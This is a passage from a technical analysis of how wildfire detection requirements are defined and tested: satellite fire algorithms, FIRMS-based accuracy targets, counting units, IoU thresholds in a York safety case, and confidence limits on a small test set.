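GOLI, another Landsat 8 algorithm, compares channel 7 with red light, which fires affect even less than the near infrared in channel 5. Its designers set the thresholds from 39 million fire-free pixels, so a pixel counts as fire when its combination of red and short-wave infrared would be very unusual for ordinary land. GOLI also compares each candidate with its surroundings, but it starts with a square 5 pixels wide and enlarges it, up to 61 pixels, only until it contains enough background, so the ploughed field 800 metres away might not affect the label. In simulations GOLI found smaller and cooler fires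 than the Schroeder tests did, so a detector trained on its labels would have a somewhat different target.

MODIS, an instrument on NASA's Terra and Aqua satellites, has much coarser pixels, each about a kilometre across and roughly the area of 1,100 Landsat pixels. *The collection 6 MODIS active fire detection algorithm and fire products* (Giglio, Schroeder and Justice, 2016) defines a fire pixel as one that contains "one or more actively burning fires" when the satellite passes, so one fire pixel may cover a single burning field or dozens of separate fires.

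The algorithm relies mainly on brightness temperature at a wavelength of 4 micrometres. This is the temperature at which a perfect emitter filling the pixel would give off the measured light, and it can be far below the temperature of the flames. The algorithm marks a pixel as a possible fire if its brightness temperature is above 360 kelvin by day or 320 kelvin at night. It can also mark a cooler pixel that stands out from its surroundings. By day, further tests reject likely false alarms, such as sunlight glinting off water or warm clearings in a cool forest.

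Giglio and colleagues define a fire separately from the tests, so it makes sense to ask how often the tests are wrong. That question no longer makes sense if the York requirement defines a fire by the Schroeder conditions.

The MODIS algorithm also sorts pixels into five classes (fire, non-fire, cloud, missing data and unknown), while the York detector's masks have only fire and no fire. When thick cloud covers a burning hillside, the label "cloud" correctly indicates that the satellite couldn't check for fire. The label "no fire" would be false, and a reader couldn't distinguish it from the same label on a clear view of unburned forest.

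NASA now distributes Landsat detections for the continental United States and most of Canada and Mexico in FIRMS, alongside those from MODIS. A tester who takes "fires" from FIRMS therefore needs to specify which instrument detected them, since one record may describe a 30-metre square and another a square kilometre.

### Hard examples

Difficult cases such as gas flares and smouldering peat show how much the definitions differ. The results below are what the Schroeder tests would usually give during the day, although the result in any particular case depends on its heat, size and surroundings.

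| Example | Is something burning? | Tests on a single image | After checking earlier images | Is it a wildfire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas flare | Yes | Fire | Persistent source | No |
| Steel mill | Yes, in furnaces | Often fire | Persistent source | No |
| Hot factory roof | No | Sometimes fire | Persistent source or bright surface | No |
| Stubble burn | Yes | Fire if hot enough | Usually still fire | No, while controlled |
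| Smouldering peat | Yes | Often no fire | Persistent source if found before | Possibly |
| Fire under a forest canopy | Yes | Often no fire | No change | Possibly |
| Active volcano | Usually not; lava is molten rock | Fire | Persistent source if it stays active | No, unless lava ignites vegetation |

A gas flare is a real flame, so whether detecting one is an error depends on who is using the data. A fire service would want flares left out, but a researcher estimating emissions would need all of them. Giglio and colleagues extended their algorithm to the oceans partly to help people monitor offshore flares.

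Even the people who evaluate an algorithm may not count every unwanted detection as an error. For example, when Giglio and colleagues measured false alarms, they left out industrial heat sources such as steel mills, because users can easily identify sites that are repeatedly hot. That is reasonable if someone does filter them out. But the York team took its limit on false alerts from the existing fire service, and a limit that excludes steel mills isn't directly comparable with a count of alerts that includes them.

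The hot roof is the clearest mistake in the table, since nothing is burning. Peat is more worrying because the fire is real. Smouldering peat is often around 500 kelvin, or 227°C, far cooler than flaming wood. Planck's law, which relates an object's temperature to the light it emits, implies that a square metre at 500 kelvin gives off about one five-hundredth as much light in channel 7 as a square metre at 950 kelvin. A 900-square-metre pixel filled with such peat would emit less than half as much as 4 square metres of burning wood, the amount that the daytime tests have an even chance of finding. The tests could easily miss the peat in bright sunlight.

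At night the same pixel would emit nearly five times the threshold and should count as fire, provided that the peat is burning at the surface and smoke doesn't hide it. The York detector works only by day, so it wouldn't benefit from the more sensitive test. The history check could also mislabel the fire, because peat can smoulder for weeks. If Landsat detected the fire on one pass and again 16 days later, the algorithm would put the second detection in the same category as a steel mill, as a persistent source.

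A fire on the forest floor can be hot enough to detect in the open but go undetected because the canopy blocks its light. Giglio and colleagues couldn't measure how many such fires MODIS missed, because the sharper satellite images they used for comparison rarely showed them either. A requirement limited to fires that satisfy the Schroeder conditions would exclude most fires hidden by the canopy.

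The history checks do little to separate stubble burns from wildfires, because a field that burns once a year has usually been cool for the past 176 days. In an image of northern India dominated by agricultural fires, they changed only 73 of 4,737 detections. That is correct for an algorithm that detects burning vegetation, but a fire service would get thousands of fire pixels with no indication of which fires were out of control.

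Labels can take human intentions into account by starting with fires that officials have already recorded as wildfires. For a data set of Sentinel-2 images covering 25 wildfires in California, Mitra, Narimani and Farajpoor (2026) combined public records of fire perimeters with annotations by analysts. A steel mill is unlikely to enter such a data set as a fire, however hot it gets. But a perimeter can enclose land that has finished burning, so someone still has to decide which pixels were burning when the satellite passed. Official records also omit small fires that nobody reported, which are the ones an early warning system would be most useful for finding.

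Even with perfect records, a classifier couldn't recognise a wildfire from heat alone. A controlled stubble burn becomes a wildfire when the wind carries it past its planned boundary, but at first it looks much the same from orbit.

The York team left this judgement to the expert on the ground who receives the compressed image. The expert could dismiss many industrial alerts using information the satellite lacks, such as earlier images or a map of flares and steel mills. For a burning field, they might have to look up a burn permit or call the farmer.

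## Taking the target from an existing fire service

The 95% detection target and the limit of 52 false alerts a month both come from FIRMS. Hawkins and colleagues treat FIRMS as the current standard for finding fires from space, and argue that the new detector must match its omission error and its rate of false alerts.

The argument is attractive because it is hard to say from first principles how many fires a satellite should be allowed to miss. Fire services already work with FIRMS, so a detector that does as well as FIRMS should leave them no worse off. The stop-sign requirement used a careful human driver as a benchmark for much the same reason.

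The argument holds only if the risk under the existing service is acceptable and the figures for both systems count the same fires and the same errors. The team built the detector because FIRMS is slow. They estimated that a fire that becomes visible just after a satellite has passed could burn for about 51 hours before FIRMS reports it. They wanted to match FIRMS's accuracy and report fires sooner, but fires are usually smaller earlier on, which makes them harder to detect.

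It also matters whether the detector replaces FIRMS or runs alongside it. Hawkins and colleagues expect responders to have other sources of information, which suggests that it would run alongside FIRMS. Any fire that only the new detector finds would then be a gain, even if it finds few fires overall. But the false alerts from the two systems would add up, so a fire service that receives 52 a month from each would have 104 to deal with.

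### The arithmetic behind 52

Hawkins and colleagues say that FIRMS detects around 5,000 wildfires in the United States in an average month, of which about 52 are false, an error rate of 1.04%. Elsewhere they give the FIRMS false positive error as 1.2%, which would mean about 60 false alerts a month. For the 1.2% they cite a 1983 report on an Australian bushfire, written long before FIRMS existed. They presumably misnumbered the citation, since Giglio and colleagues report the same figure for MODIS.

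The choice of region matters far more than the difference between 52 and 60. The team applied the national figure to Oregon, calling US detections "indicative" of the performance needed there. If Oregon accounts for 5% of US detections, or 250 a month, two or three of those would be false at the FIRMS error rate. A detector that raised 250 alerts with 52 false ones would meet the limit, although one alert in five would be wrong. To match the FIRMS error rate, it could raise only about one-twentieth as many false alerts.

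### Which fires the 5% describes

The 5% omission error comes from a test of the MODIS algorithm by Giglio and colleagues. The test was unusually good because Terra, one of the satellites carrying MODIS, also carries ASTER, which images a narrower strip of ground in finer detail. Both instruments record a fire at the same moment, so differences between them can't come from the fire spreading or going out between images. Giglio and colleagues made fire maps with 30-metre pixels from the ASTER images, then counted the ASTER fire pixels inside each one-kilometre MODIS pixel.

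To choose the images, they divided the world into about 640 cells, each 900 km across, and split the years 2001 to 2006 into three periods. For each cell and period, they selected the ASTER scenes with the most MODIS fire pixels, up to three, plus at least one random scene. They excluded open ocean, deserts and polar regions, which left 2,466 scenes, each 60 by 60 km.

Choosing scenes by their MODIS detections favours places where MODIS worked. Giglio and colleagues point out that these scenes also contained many fires that MODIS missed. But an area with only small fires, none of which MODIS found, would probably have entered the sample only by chance. The omission error across all the world's fires may therefore be even higher than the one they measured:

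| ASTER fire pixels inside one MODIS pixel | Ground those pixels cover | Share that MODIS missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | At least 0.09 hectares | 86.2% |
| 140 or more | At least 12.6 hectares | Under 10% |
| More than about 250 | More than about 22.5 hectares | About 5% |

Each ASTER pixel covers 900 square metres, so 250 of them cover 22.5 hectares. The area actually burning may be much smaller, because a few square metres of flame can be enough to mark a pixel as fire. The York detector's scope starts at fires of 30 by 30 metres, or one pixel, and even its largest size class starts at 90 by 90 metres, or nine pixels.

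So the 5% figure describes MODIS on very large fires, but the York requirement applies it to fires that may be 250 times smaller. Matching MODIS on fires of all sizes would mean finding 13.8% of them. A detector that found 60% would find more than four times as many fires as MODIS and still fail the York requirement.

The safety case justifies its 95% target by parity with FIRMS, but parity doesn't support a target that high. A strict target isn't dangerous in itself, and a fire service would prefer 95% to 13.8%. But if the developers later found that they could detect only 80% of one-pixel fires, the FIRMS comparison would give them no good reason to reject the detector. To reject it, they would need an argument about what happens to people near the fires it misses.

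The 95% target may be too lenient for large fires. Giglio and colleagues counted MODIS pixels, and a large wildfire covers many of them. They attribute the missed 5% to things like thick smoke and burned ground beside the flames, which can hide part of a large fire, so MODIS could miss those parts and still find the fire. A detector that completely missed one large wildfire in 20 would meet the target, but it would probably be much worse than the existing service.

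The parity figure also varies by region. MODIS detected 7% of fires of all sizes in the Middle East and 26% in Australia and New Zealand, mainly because typical fire sizes differ. A fair comparison for Oregon would need to use fires similar to Oregon's.

Results from a system already in orbit suggest how demanding a 95% detection rate is. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (Rötzer, Pörtge and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for nine satellites run by the Munich company OroraTech. The best model scored 0.744 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, when whole fires were counted. At that score, a recall of 95% would mean a precision of only about 61%. The comparison is rough, since OroraTech's pixels are 200 metres across and its detector uses a single infrared band, but a high detection rate can clearly bring many false alarms.

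### What the false alarm figure leaves out

Giglio and colleagues measured the 1.2% commission error on daytime images from the same set of scenes. They inspected by eye each MODIS fire pixel where ASTER showed no fire. They excluded industrial heat sources. They also accepted a detection as correct if ASTER showed fire in a neighbouring MODIS pixel, to allow for the sensor blurring light across pixel edges and for small errors in aligning the two images.

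The industrial exemption makes the York limit stricter than parity, because an alert about a steel mill would count towards the system's monthly allowance of 52. Accepting neighbouring pixels has a similar effect. A MODIS detection could be a kilometre from the nearest flame and still count as correct, but an alert that far out would break the York system's 200-metre location limit. MLSR3 is more lenient in one way, because it counts false reports only in frames without a fire. A York frame covers 32.5 by 19.6 km, so a false report about a hot roof 15 km from a real fire might not count.

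The rules for counting false alerts can determine whether a detector meets the target. Suppose that in one month FIRMS makes 5,000 detections, of which 52 are false under the MODIS rules, 150 are industrial sites and 100 are next to a real fire. If the tester counted all three groups as false, a new detector with exactly the same output would have 302 false alerts, almost six times the limit of 52.

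The 1.2% is also a global average. False alarms were more common in densely wooded areas, so the average may be a poor guide to the forests of Oregon. And it applies to only one version of the algorithm. The previous version had a commission error of 2.4%, which would have allowed 120 false alerts among 5,000 detections instead of 60. The newer version halved the number that parity allows, but sending a crew to the wrong place does as much harm as before.

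### The other sensor in FIRMS

FIRMS also uses VIIRS, an instrument on newer satellites. Its pixels are 375 metres across, and each covers about a seventh of the area of a MODIS pixel. If parity means matching the whole service, the VIIRS error rates matter too.

Schroeder (2014) estimated false alarms by sampling daytime detections from 12 regions and checking their locations on Google Earth. The commission error was 0.03% globally and 1.2% in eastern China, where sunlight reflecting off large industrial roofs caused many of the errors. These figures cover only detections of normal confidence. The algorithm labeled about 11% of daytime detections low-confidence, and on average about 6% of those were false.

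The two groups combined have a commission error of roughly 0.7%. Among 5,000 detections, that would be about 34 false alerts, compared with one or two if the user ignored the low-confidence group. Both counts are below 52, so a detector could meet the York limit and still raise more false alerts than VIIRS. The VIIRS error figures may be somewhat too low, because Google Earth can show that a detection falls on a warehouse but usually can't show whether a field was burning at a particular moment.

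Schroeder gave no omission rate for VIIRS. Landsat 8 was the obvious reference, but on any given day it and the satellite carrying VIIRS passed over the same place about three hours apart on average, long enough for a fire to grow, move or go out. In a review, NOAA (2015), the US weather and ocean agency, supported the accuracy of its VIIRS fire product partly by reference to MODIS, because the algorithms were related and researchers had tested MODIS against ASTER. The MODIS tests are some evidence that the method works, but they can't supply an omission rate for VIIRS, because the smallest fire a sensor can detect depends heavily on its pixel size.

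Later checks had similar limits. *Validated Maturity Science Review For VIIRS 750m and 375m Active Fire algorithms* (Csiszar, 2020) compared detections from the VIIRS on the NOAA-20 satellite with those from an older satellite carrying the same instrument. It also used sharper images from aircraft and a small amount of field data. It found false fires at solar farms, including the Topaz plant in California. Comparing two copies of a sensor is a weak test for such errors, because the same panels can cause false detections in both.

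The aircraft images are more informative. During the Williams Flats fire in August 2019, an aircraft recorded the flames in 20-metre pixels within about a minute of a VIIRS pass. But crews usually fly to known fires, so these flights are better for checking a fire's outline than for counting fires that everyone missed.

NASA (2025) lists VIIRS fire detection as validated to stage 1, while Giglio and colleagues report stage 3 for MODIS, on a scale where higher stages require broader evidence. VIIRS, the newer sensor, probably misses fewer small fires, but there is less evidence about what it misses.

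### When the detector sees more than its reference

A tester might try to avoid borrowed error rates by comparing the new detector's alerts directly with FIRMS detections. This works badly if the new detector can see smaller fires. Suppose 1,000 fires are burning, and the existing service has found 140 of them. The new detector finds 950, including all 140, and raises no false alarms:

| | Against the actual fires | Against the existing service |
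|---|---|---|
| Fires to find | 1,000 | 140 |
| Recall | 95% | 100% |
| Reports scored as false | 0 | 810 |
| Commission error | 0% | 85% |

The tester scores 810 real fires as false alarms because the reference doesn't contain them. A worse detector that found only the 140 known fires would get a perfect score. Developers who used this test to choose between models would favor models that miss small fires.

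Schroeder compared two VIIRS fire products using data from August 2013. Only 43% of the daytime fire pixels in the 375-metre product coincided with fire pixels in the older 750-metre product, and only 10% did at night. Treating the coarser product as correct would give the finer one commission errors of 57% by day and 90% at night. But Schroeder's visual checks found very few false alarms, so most of the unmatched pixels were probably real fires that the coarser product had missed.

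The York team had a different problem with FIRMS, which supplied their targets but couldn't be used to check whether the detector met them. They had planned to compare the detector's locations with FIRMS detections in their simulated passes over Oregon, but decided that FIRMS was unreliable for this because too much time separated the VIIRS and Landsat images.

The independent verification team used the FIRMS database to find images that contained fires. This is a practical way to find examples, but it leaves out the fires that FIRMS missed, so the resulting set can't show whether the new detector misses fewer fires than FIRMS.

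### FireSat and a moving benchmark

FireSat has made this a practical problem. The nonprofit Earth Fire Alliance and the company Muon Space are building it as a constellation of more than 50 satellites dedicated to finding wildfires. Muon Space launched the first three operational satellites on 7 July 2026 and says they can detect fires as small as 5 by 5 metres (Muon Space, 2026). A Business Wire release gives FireSat's pixel size as 50 metres, so a fire that small would fill 1% of a pixel. The same fire would fill about 0.0025% of a MODIS pixel.

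In 2025 FireSat's prototype found a small roadside fire in Oregon that other satellites observing the region had missed. If those satellites had been the only reference, the detection would have counted as a false alarm. But according to Michael Falkowski, Earth Fire Alliance's lead scientist, someone had started the fire by dragging trailer chains behind a truck (Rabie, 2026, *How a New Satellite Constellation Is Rewriting the Rules of Early Wildfire Detection*).

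Muon Space's chief executive, Jonny Dyer, also told Rabie that FireSat was finding fires "that people didn't even know existed". That is plausible for such a sensitive instrument, but a fire nobody knew about has no record to confirm it, so it looks like a false alarm when detections are compared with existing records.

Google's *A breakthrough in wildfire detection* describes flying the sensors over controlled burns before the launch to validate the detection model. This is a good way to measure missed fires, since the team knows where and when something is burning. It is much less useful for measuring false alarms, which tend to come from places like solar farms and factory roofs.

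FireSat's software also compares each spot with earlier images and considers local weather and nearby infrastructure. According to R&D World, it takes known industrial sources into account too, and computers on the ground further validate the detections. These steps should reduce false alarms, but they are part of the detection process, so someone still has to test the result independently.

Fire agencies may be able to provide that test. Earth Fire Alliance slides published by the National Academies list user feedback and operational readiness among the prototype's purposes. Callaway (2026), in *Inside the race to spot wildfires before they spiral out of control*, reports that some fire services were already using its data to prepare. In early October 2026, the three new satellites were still in commissioning (checks before full service) and were sending early data to fire agencies and scientists.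 Crews who visit the reported locations could count the false alerts, but they would learn little about fires that FireSat missed. No measured rate for either error appears to be public yet.

Google Research expects FireSat to provide "novel ground truth" for scientists and AI developers. FireSat's detections could then become the reference for other systems, including a detector like York's. They would be a much better reference than MODIS for small fires, but if FireSat mistook a solar farm for a fire, other detectors would be required to report a fire there too.

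FIRMS has also changed and now includes Landsat detections. NASA makes these available within 30 minutes of a satellite pass, but Landsat 8 and 9 together cover most places only once every eight days. FIRMS might find a fire in Oregon that shows up in only one Landsat pixel on the day of a pass, but on the other seven days it would depend on coarser sensors that would probably miss the fire. No single omission rate therefore describes the service.

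The number of detections changes too. A fire that fills one MODIS pixel may also appear as dozens of Landsat pixels, so the monthly total can rise even if no more fires are burning. At the same error rate, false detections would rise in proportion. The York system requirement limits false alerts to the rate of the "current fire alert service" and gives that rate as 52 a month. As FIRMS adds sensors, these become different limits, and a detector could match the service's rate while exceeding 52 a month.

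## Pixels, tiles and fires: what is counted as one error

The requirement "detect 95% of fires" is ambiguous unless it specifies the unit to count. A tester could count pixels, tiles, frames, clusters of touching pixels or whole fires, and the same detector could get a different score for each unit.

Suppose a frame contains one large fire and eight small ones. The large fire covers 960 pixels (86 hectares) across four tiles, and smoke hides two strips of it, so its label has three separate clusters. The small fires cover 5 pixels each and are all in other tiles. The detector marks 950 pixels of the large fire, including some in every tile and cluster. It also marks all of one small fire but misses the other seven.

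| Unit | Number in the scene | Number found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame with fire | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Fire pixel | 1,000 | 955 | 95.5% |
| Tile with fire | 12 | 5 | 42% |
| Cluster of touching pixels | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Fire | 9 | 2 | 22% |

The detector meets a 95% target when scored by frame or by pixel, but falls far short when scored by any other unit. The fire service would probably already know about an 86-hectare fire, so it most needed alerts for the seven fires the detector missed.

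Real data are nearly as lopsided. In the test part of the California data set by Mitra and colleagues, clusters of fewer than ten pixels make up about 64% of all clusters but hold only 12% of the fire pixels. A detector that missed all of these clusters could still find 88% of the fire pixels. The choice of unit also affects how reliable the labels appear. An analyst could not confirm fire in about 30% of the image tiles that the labelling rule had marked as containing it, but those tiles held only about 1% of the fire pixels.

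### Matching a detection to a fire

Counting whole fires seems closest to what a fire service needs, but a mask doesn't show which pixels belong to the same fire, so developers usually treat each cluster of touching pixels as one fire. They also have to decide whether pixels that touch only at a corner belong together, and how much of a cluster the detector must mark for the fire to count as detected.

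Rötzer and colleagues added a score of this kind for OroraTech's satellites because large fires can dominate a pixel score. They group pixels into one cluster even if they touch only at a corner, and they count a fire as found if the detector marks any part of it. A reported cluster is correct if it overlaps any labelled fire. These rules suit an alert service, since one correct pixel is enough to send someone to look. But in an image with at least one fire, a detector that marked the entire image would get a perfect score, because its single cluster would overlap every fire. Rötzer and colleagues also report a pixel score, on which such a detector would do badly.

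Counting errors by image is more forgiving still. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) tested two detectors that draw boxes around fire and smoke in ordinary camera images. Their mean average precision was only about 0.75, partly because the score penalises misplaced boxes and missed second boxes. But both detectors almost perfectly separated images that contained fire or smoke from images that did not. An image-level alarm can still be right by accident, because a box around a cloud counts as a success if there is smoke elsewhere in the image.

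Sandireddy then set each detector's alarm threshold to miss no more than 5% of the images with fire or smoke. Both detectors met that target overall, but they found only 91% to 92% of the images with smoke but no visible flames, which may be the most important case for early warning. Easier images with both fire and smoke raised the overall rate enough to meet the target.

### Scores by fire size

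Reporting results by fire size keeps the results for large fires from obscuring those for small ones. *Scale-based Approach for Active Wildfire Segmentation on Satellite Imagery* (Kovaleski, Premebida and Paulo, 2026) divides Landsat 8 image patches by the size of the largest fire cluster in each, with a cutoff of 16 pixels, or 1.44 hectares. The York team's "large" class starts at 9 pixels, so some of its large fires would count as small under this cutoff.

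Kovaleski and colleagues trained three networks on small fires only. The best, a U-Net, found about 99% of fire pixels in both the small-fire and the large-fire test patches. The scores are still per pixel, but no cluster in the small-fire group can count more than 16 times as much as another, so the score for that group reflects performance on small fires better than a score for the whole data set would. They left out patches without fire, however, so their results can't show how often the networks would report fire where there is none.

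Fire size mattered much more in a study of Meteosat, a weather satellite that photographs Europe and Africa every ten minutes. Vanunu, Nadler and Karnieli (2026), in *Construction and Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Near-Real-Time Fire Detection*, took their reference fires from VIIRS, whose pixels are much smaller. When a one-kilometre Meteosat pixel contained a single VIIRS detection, their two neural networks found the fire 33% to 39% of the time. When it contained five or more, they found the fire over 91% of the time.

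The choice of reference probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Kovaleski and colleagues used masks drawn on the same Landsat images that the networks received as input, so a fire too faint for Landsat was missing from both the input and the label. The VIIRS reference included many fires that Meteosat could barely register.

### The York internal test

The main numerical evidence in the wildfire safety case is a test on 1,000 labelled tiles. Hawkins and colleagues report an average mean IoU of 0.93, no false positives and 8 false negatives. An algorithm made the labels, but the counting rules would be open to question even if every label were correct.

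For each tile, the team calculated one IoU for the fire pixels and another for the non-fire pixels, then averaged the two to get the mean IoU. If the network marks nothing in a tile with a 5-pixel fire, the fire IoU is 0 but the non-fire IoU is 2,299/2,304, or 0.998, so the mean is about 0.5 for a complete miss. The team recorded no tile with a non-fire IoU below 0.99, so an average mean IoU of 0.93 implies an average fire IoU of about 0.87.

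They then turned the scores into errors:

- A tile was a false negative if its fire IoU was below 0.3.
- A tile was a false positive if its non-fire IoU was below 0.99.

A 48 by 48 tile has 2,304 pixels. If it contains no fire and the network marks 23 of them, the non-fire IoU is 2,281/2,304, or 0.9900, which is just high enough to avoid a false positive. At 30 metres per pixel, the network could mark about 2 hectares as fire where there was none. The team's second internal test used 1,428 tiles from Oregon. A network that marked 23 pixels in each would mark about 30 square kilometres as fire with no false positives under this rule.

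Some tolerance is reasonable, because a few wrong pixels at the edge of a real fire shouldn't count as a false alarm. On a tile with no fire, though, even one marked pixel could trigger an alert.

Applied literally, the rules would count such an alert as a miss. If the network marks a few pixels in a tile with no fire, the zero overlap gives a fire IoU of 0, so the tile is a false negative. In that case, at most eight tiles could contain a small false alarm. The team seems more likely to have applied the 0.3 threshold only to tiles with labelled fires. The published counts would then be consistent with any number of false alarms of up to 23 pixels.

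The false-positive rule also catches large misses. If the network marked nothing in a tile with 24 or more fire pixels, the non-fire IoU would fall below 0.99. The team recorded no such tile, so the network never completely missed a fire that large.

The University of York describes the rule differently in its guidance. There, a tile is a false negative only if its score is below the threshold and the network classified the whole tile as having no fire. The two versions disagree about some simple cases:

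| What happens in the tile | Fire IoU | Miss in the safety case? | Miss in the guidance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network marks 2 pixels of a 10-pixel fire | 0.20 | Yes | No |
| The network marks a 1-pixel fire and 3 pixels beside it | 0.25 | Yes | No |
| The network misses a 5-pixel fire and marks 5 pixels a kilometre away | 0 | Yes | No |
| The network finds a 50-pixel fire but misses a separate 5-pixel fire | 0.91 | No | No |

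The safety case is too strict in the second row, since the alert would take a crew to the right place. The guidance is too lenient in the third, where the alert would be off by far more than the permitted 200 metres. Neither version records the missed fire in the last row, although the requirement is to find 95% of fires. Both documents give a false negative rate of 0.8%, which is possible if the network marked nothing in the eight tiles.

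Hawkins and colleagues say they chose the two thresholds by analysing the IoU scores. They don't mention using separate data for this, so they may have set the thresholds after seeing the results. They also cite the IoU scores as evidence that the masks were always within 6 pixels of the fire, but IoU doesn't measure distance. If the network marks all of a 20-pixel fire and one stray pixel 900 metres away, the IoU is still 0.95.

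### Eight misses out of how many?

The University of York concludes that the network found 99.2% of all visible active fires in the test data. That figure comes from dividing 8 by 1,000 and subtracting the result from 100%, but the 1,000 are tiles, and some of them may contain no fire. The published account doesn't give the number of tiles that contain fire.

Dividing by the number of tiles with fire gives a higher miss rate. The table also shows 95% confidence limits. Over many random samples, 95% of the ranges between such limits would contain the true rate.

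| Tiles that contain fire | Miss rate with 8 misses | 95% confidence limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 0.35% to 1.57% |
| 500 | 1.6% | 0.7% to 3.1% |
| 200 | 4.0% | 1.7% to 7.7% |
| 160 | 5.0% | 2.2% to 9.6% |
| 100 | 8.0% | 3.5% to 15.2% |

The network meets the 95% target on this test if at least 160 tiles contain fire. For the upper limit to be below 5% as well, about 310 or more must contain fire. There may well be that many, because the team added extra fire images to its development data, but a reader can't check. Even then, the result would be a rate per tile, so a tile with three fires would count once and a fire that crosses four tiles would count four times.

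The test found no false positives in 1,000 tiles, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.37%, the upper 95% confidence limit. A full frame of 2,100 by 1,575 pixels contains about 1,400 tiles, more than the whole test. At a rate of 0.37%, the network would raise about five false alarms per frame, and it processes a frame every five seconds. If half the test tiles contained fire, only the other 500 could test for false alarms, and the upper limit would double.

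These limits also assume that the tiles are independent, which is doubtful. The team cut its tiles from larger ones, so several may show the same fire under the same smoke. If 200 fire tiles came from 20 fires, the effective sample size could be closer to 20 than to 200. *AI4Fire* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used 196 camera images from only 17 fires, and calculated uncertainty by resampling whole fires instead of single images. This usually gives wider limits that better reflect the uncertainty.

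The York team later changed units. It judged the verification results image by image. In the simulated passes, it counted separate detections and compared the number of false ones per pass with a monthly limit.

### When a fire starts

Time is part of the definition too. The York service's 3-hour limit runs from the start of the wildfire. Hawkins and colleagues note that FIRMS also quotes 3 hours, but measures them from the satellite's observation. Suppose an alert reaches the fire service at 1:25 pm:

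| Event that starts the clock | Time | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The fire starts | 10:00 am | 3 hours 25 minutes |
| The fire becomes detectable from orbit | 12:15 pm | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| A satellite photographs it | 1:20 pm | 5 minutes |

Only the first delay breaks the limit, and it is also the hardest to measure.

*FIgLib & SmokeyNet* (Dewangan, Pande and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Fire Ignition Library (FIgLib), a set of nearly 25,000 images of 315 fires in Southern California, taken by mountaintop cameras. Most sequences show one view about once a minute, from 40 minutes before the fire starts to 40 minutes after. The label is "no smoke" for every image before the start and "smoke" for every later one.

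An expert set the start by looking through the whole sequence and choosing the first image in which smoke was visible. Despite the library's name, this is not the moment of ignition. A fire behind a ridge may have been burning for some time by then, and a second camera might show smoke earlier. The expert could also recognise a faint smudge as smoke because it grew in later images, which a detector working in real time doesn't have.

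Dewangan and colleagues showed three experienced lab members one image from each of 62 test fires, along with the image before it. On average, they recognised 74.4% of the smoke images. SmokeyNet, the team's own detector, found 76.5% of the smoke images in the full test set. The lab members' average would therefore fall short of a requirement to detect 95% of smoke images.

The result is very different when errors are counted per fire. Dewangan and colleagues mention one test fire that SmokeyNet missed because the smoke rose behind a transmission tower. If that was the only fire it missed, SmokeyNet found 61 of 62 fires, or 98%, within the 40 minutes. It detected fires an average of 3.1 minutes after smoke first became visible. A simpler network took only 1 minute, but over a third of its smoke reports were false.

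Later work has reused these images in other ways. *AusSmoke meets MultiNatSmoke* (2026) describes several data sets that add annotations to FIgLib, and introduces a larger benchmark in which masks mark the smoke pixel by pixel, so the task becomes finding where smoke is rather than when it appears. *SmokeBench* (2025) tested general-purpose AI models that accept images, and found that all of them failed on small or early smoke. Zhao and colleagues tested six newer models, which recognised 51% to 64% of FIgLib smoke images when given one image at a time.

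Zhao and colleagues also found that labels based on time can let a model classify images without detecting smoke. They gave each model a second image, an earlier smoke-free view from the same camera. But smoke images always come after the start of the fire and clear images before it, so the time between the two pictures was enough to tell whether the later one was labeled as smoke. A model could also have scored well by reading the time printed on every image.

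They repeated the test on 168 of the images, with the times hidden and the same gaps for both kinds. The accuracy of a simple program that compares two pictures fell from 73% to 54%, close to guessing. The second image still helped the AI models find more smoke, but it raised their balanced accuracy, which also accounts for false alarms, by only about 2 percentage points.

### Satellites that pass at different times

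When one satellite supplies the reference for another, the tester has to decide how far apart two detections can be and still count as the same fire. Rötzer and colleagues compared OroraTech's detections with VIIRS observations made within 10 minutes of OroraTech's own. They drew an 800-metre buffer around each detection and merged any buffers that overlapped, so two detections up to 1.6 kilometres apart could count as one fire. In one scene, both systems found 103 fires, VIIRS alone found 33 and OroraTech alone found 3. If VIIRS is taken as correct, OroraTech's detector found 76% of the fires. The buffers allow for the satellites' location errors, but the same method couldn't test a requirement to locate fires to within 200 metres.

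Vanunu and colleagues accepted a match within 3 minutes and anywhere in a square of 3 by 3 Meteosat pixels. They measured an F1 score of 0.38 for an existing Meteosat fire product. An earlier study by Xu and colleagues used a 7-by-7 square and reported 0.47 for the same product. A larger square cannot lower the score for the same detections, but the studies also covered different regions and dates, so the larger square may explain only part of the gap.

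A less obvious problem is that their recall counts successes in pixels marked by the detector but misses in pixels marked by VIIRS. Suppose there are two fires of one pixel each, and the detector marks a block of nine pixels around the first and misses the second. That gives nine successes and one miss, for a recall of 90%, although the detector found only half the fires. Their separate results by fire size avoid this by counting VIIRS pixels for both successes and misses.

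Vanunu and colleagues also compared how early different systems detected 20 large fires. One of their networks detected 13 of the fires earlier than one of the existing products, by an average of 62 minutes. The two systems detected the other seven at the same time, so the average gain over all 20 was about 40 minutes. The comparison covered the period from 8 hours before the first VIIRS detection to 2 hours after it. It can show which system detected a fire first, but not how long the fire had been burning.

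### Checking the three-hour limit

A camera network could test part of the York limit. If smoke was visible at 10:00 am and the alert arrived after 1:00 pm, the service was certainly late, because the fire must have started before anyone could see its smoke. An alert at 12:50 pm would be harder to judge, since the fire might have started at 9:30. Planned burns have a recorded start time, but people usually light them in mild weather, when fires grow more slowly than many wildfires.

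The tester must also decide how to count fires that the service never reports. Leaving them out would make a service look faster if it missed the most difficult fires. Two studies of wildfire-detecting drones set a cutoff instead. *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending* (2026) counts a fire as missed if nothing detects it within 6 hours of ignition, while *WFDroneBench* (2026) allows 12 hours, so a fire found after 8 hours would be a miss only in the first study.

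The York requirements set no such cutoff. They allow the service to miss 5% of the wildfires its satellites photograph, but the 3-hour limit applies to "an active wildfire" without any percentage. A fire that the service never reports also breaks the 3-hour limit, so a service that found exactly 95% of fires would meet one requirement and fail the other.

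## Errors in the labels

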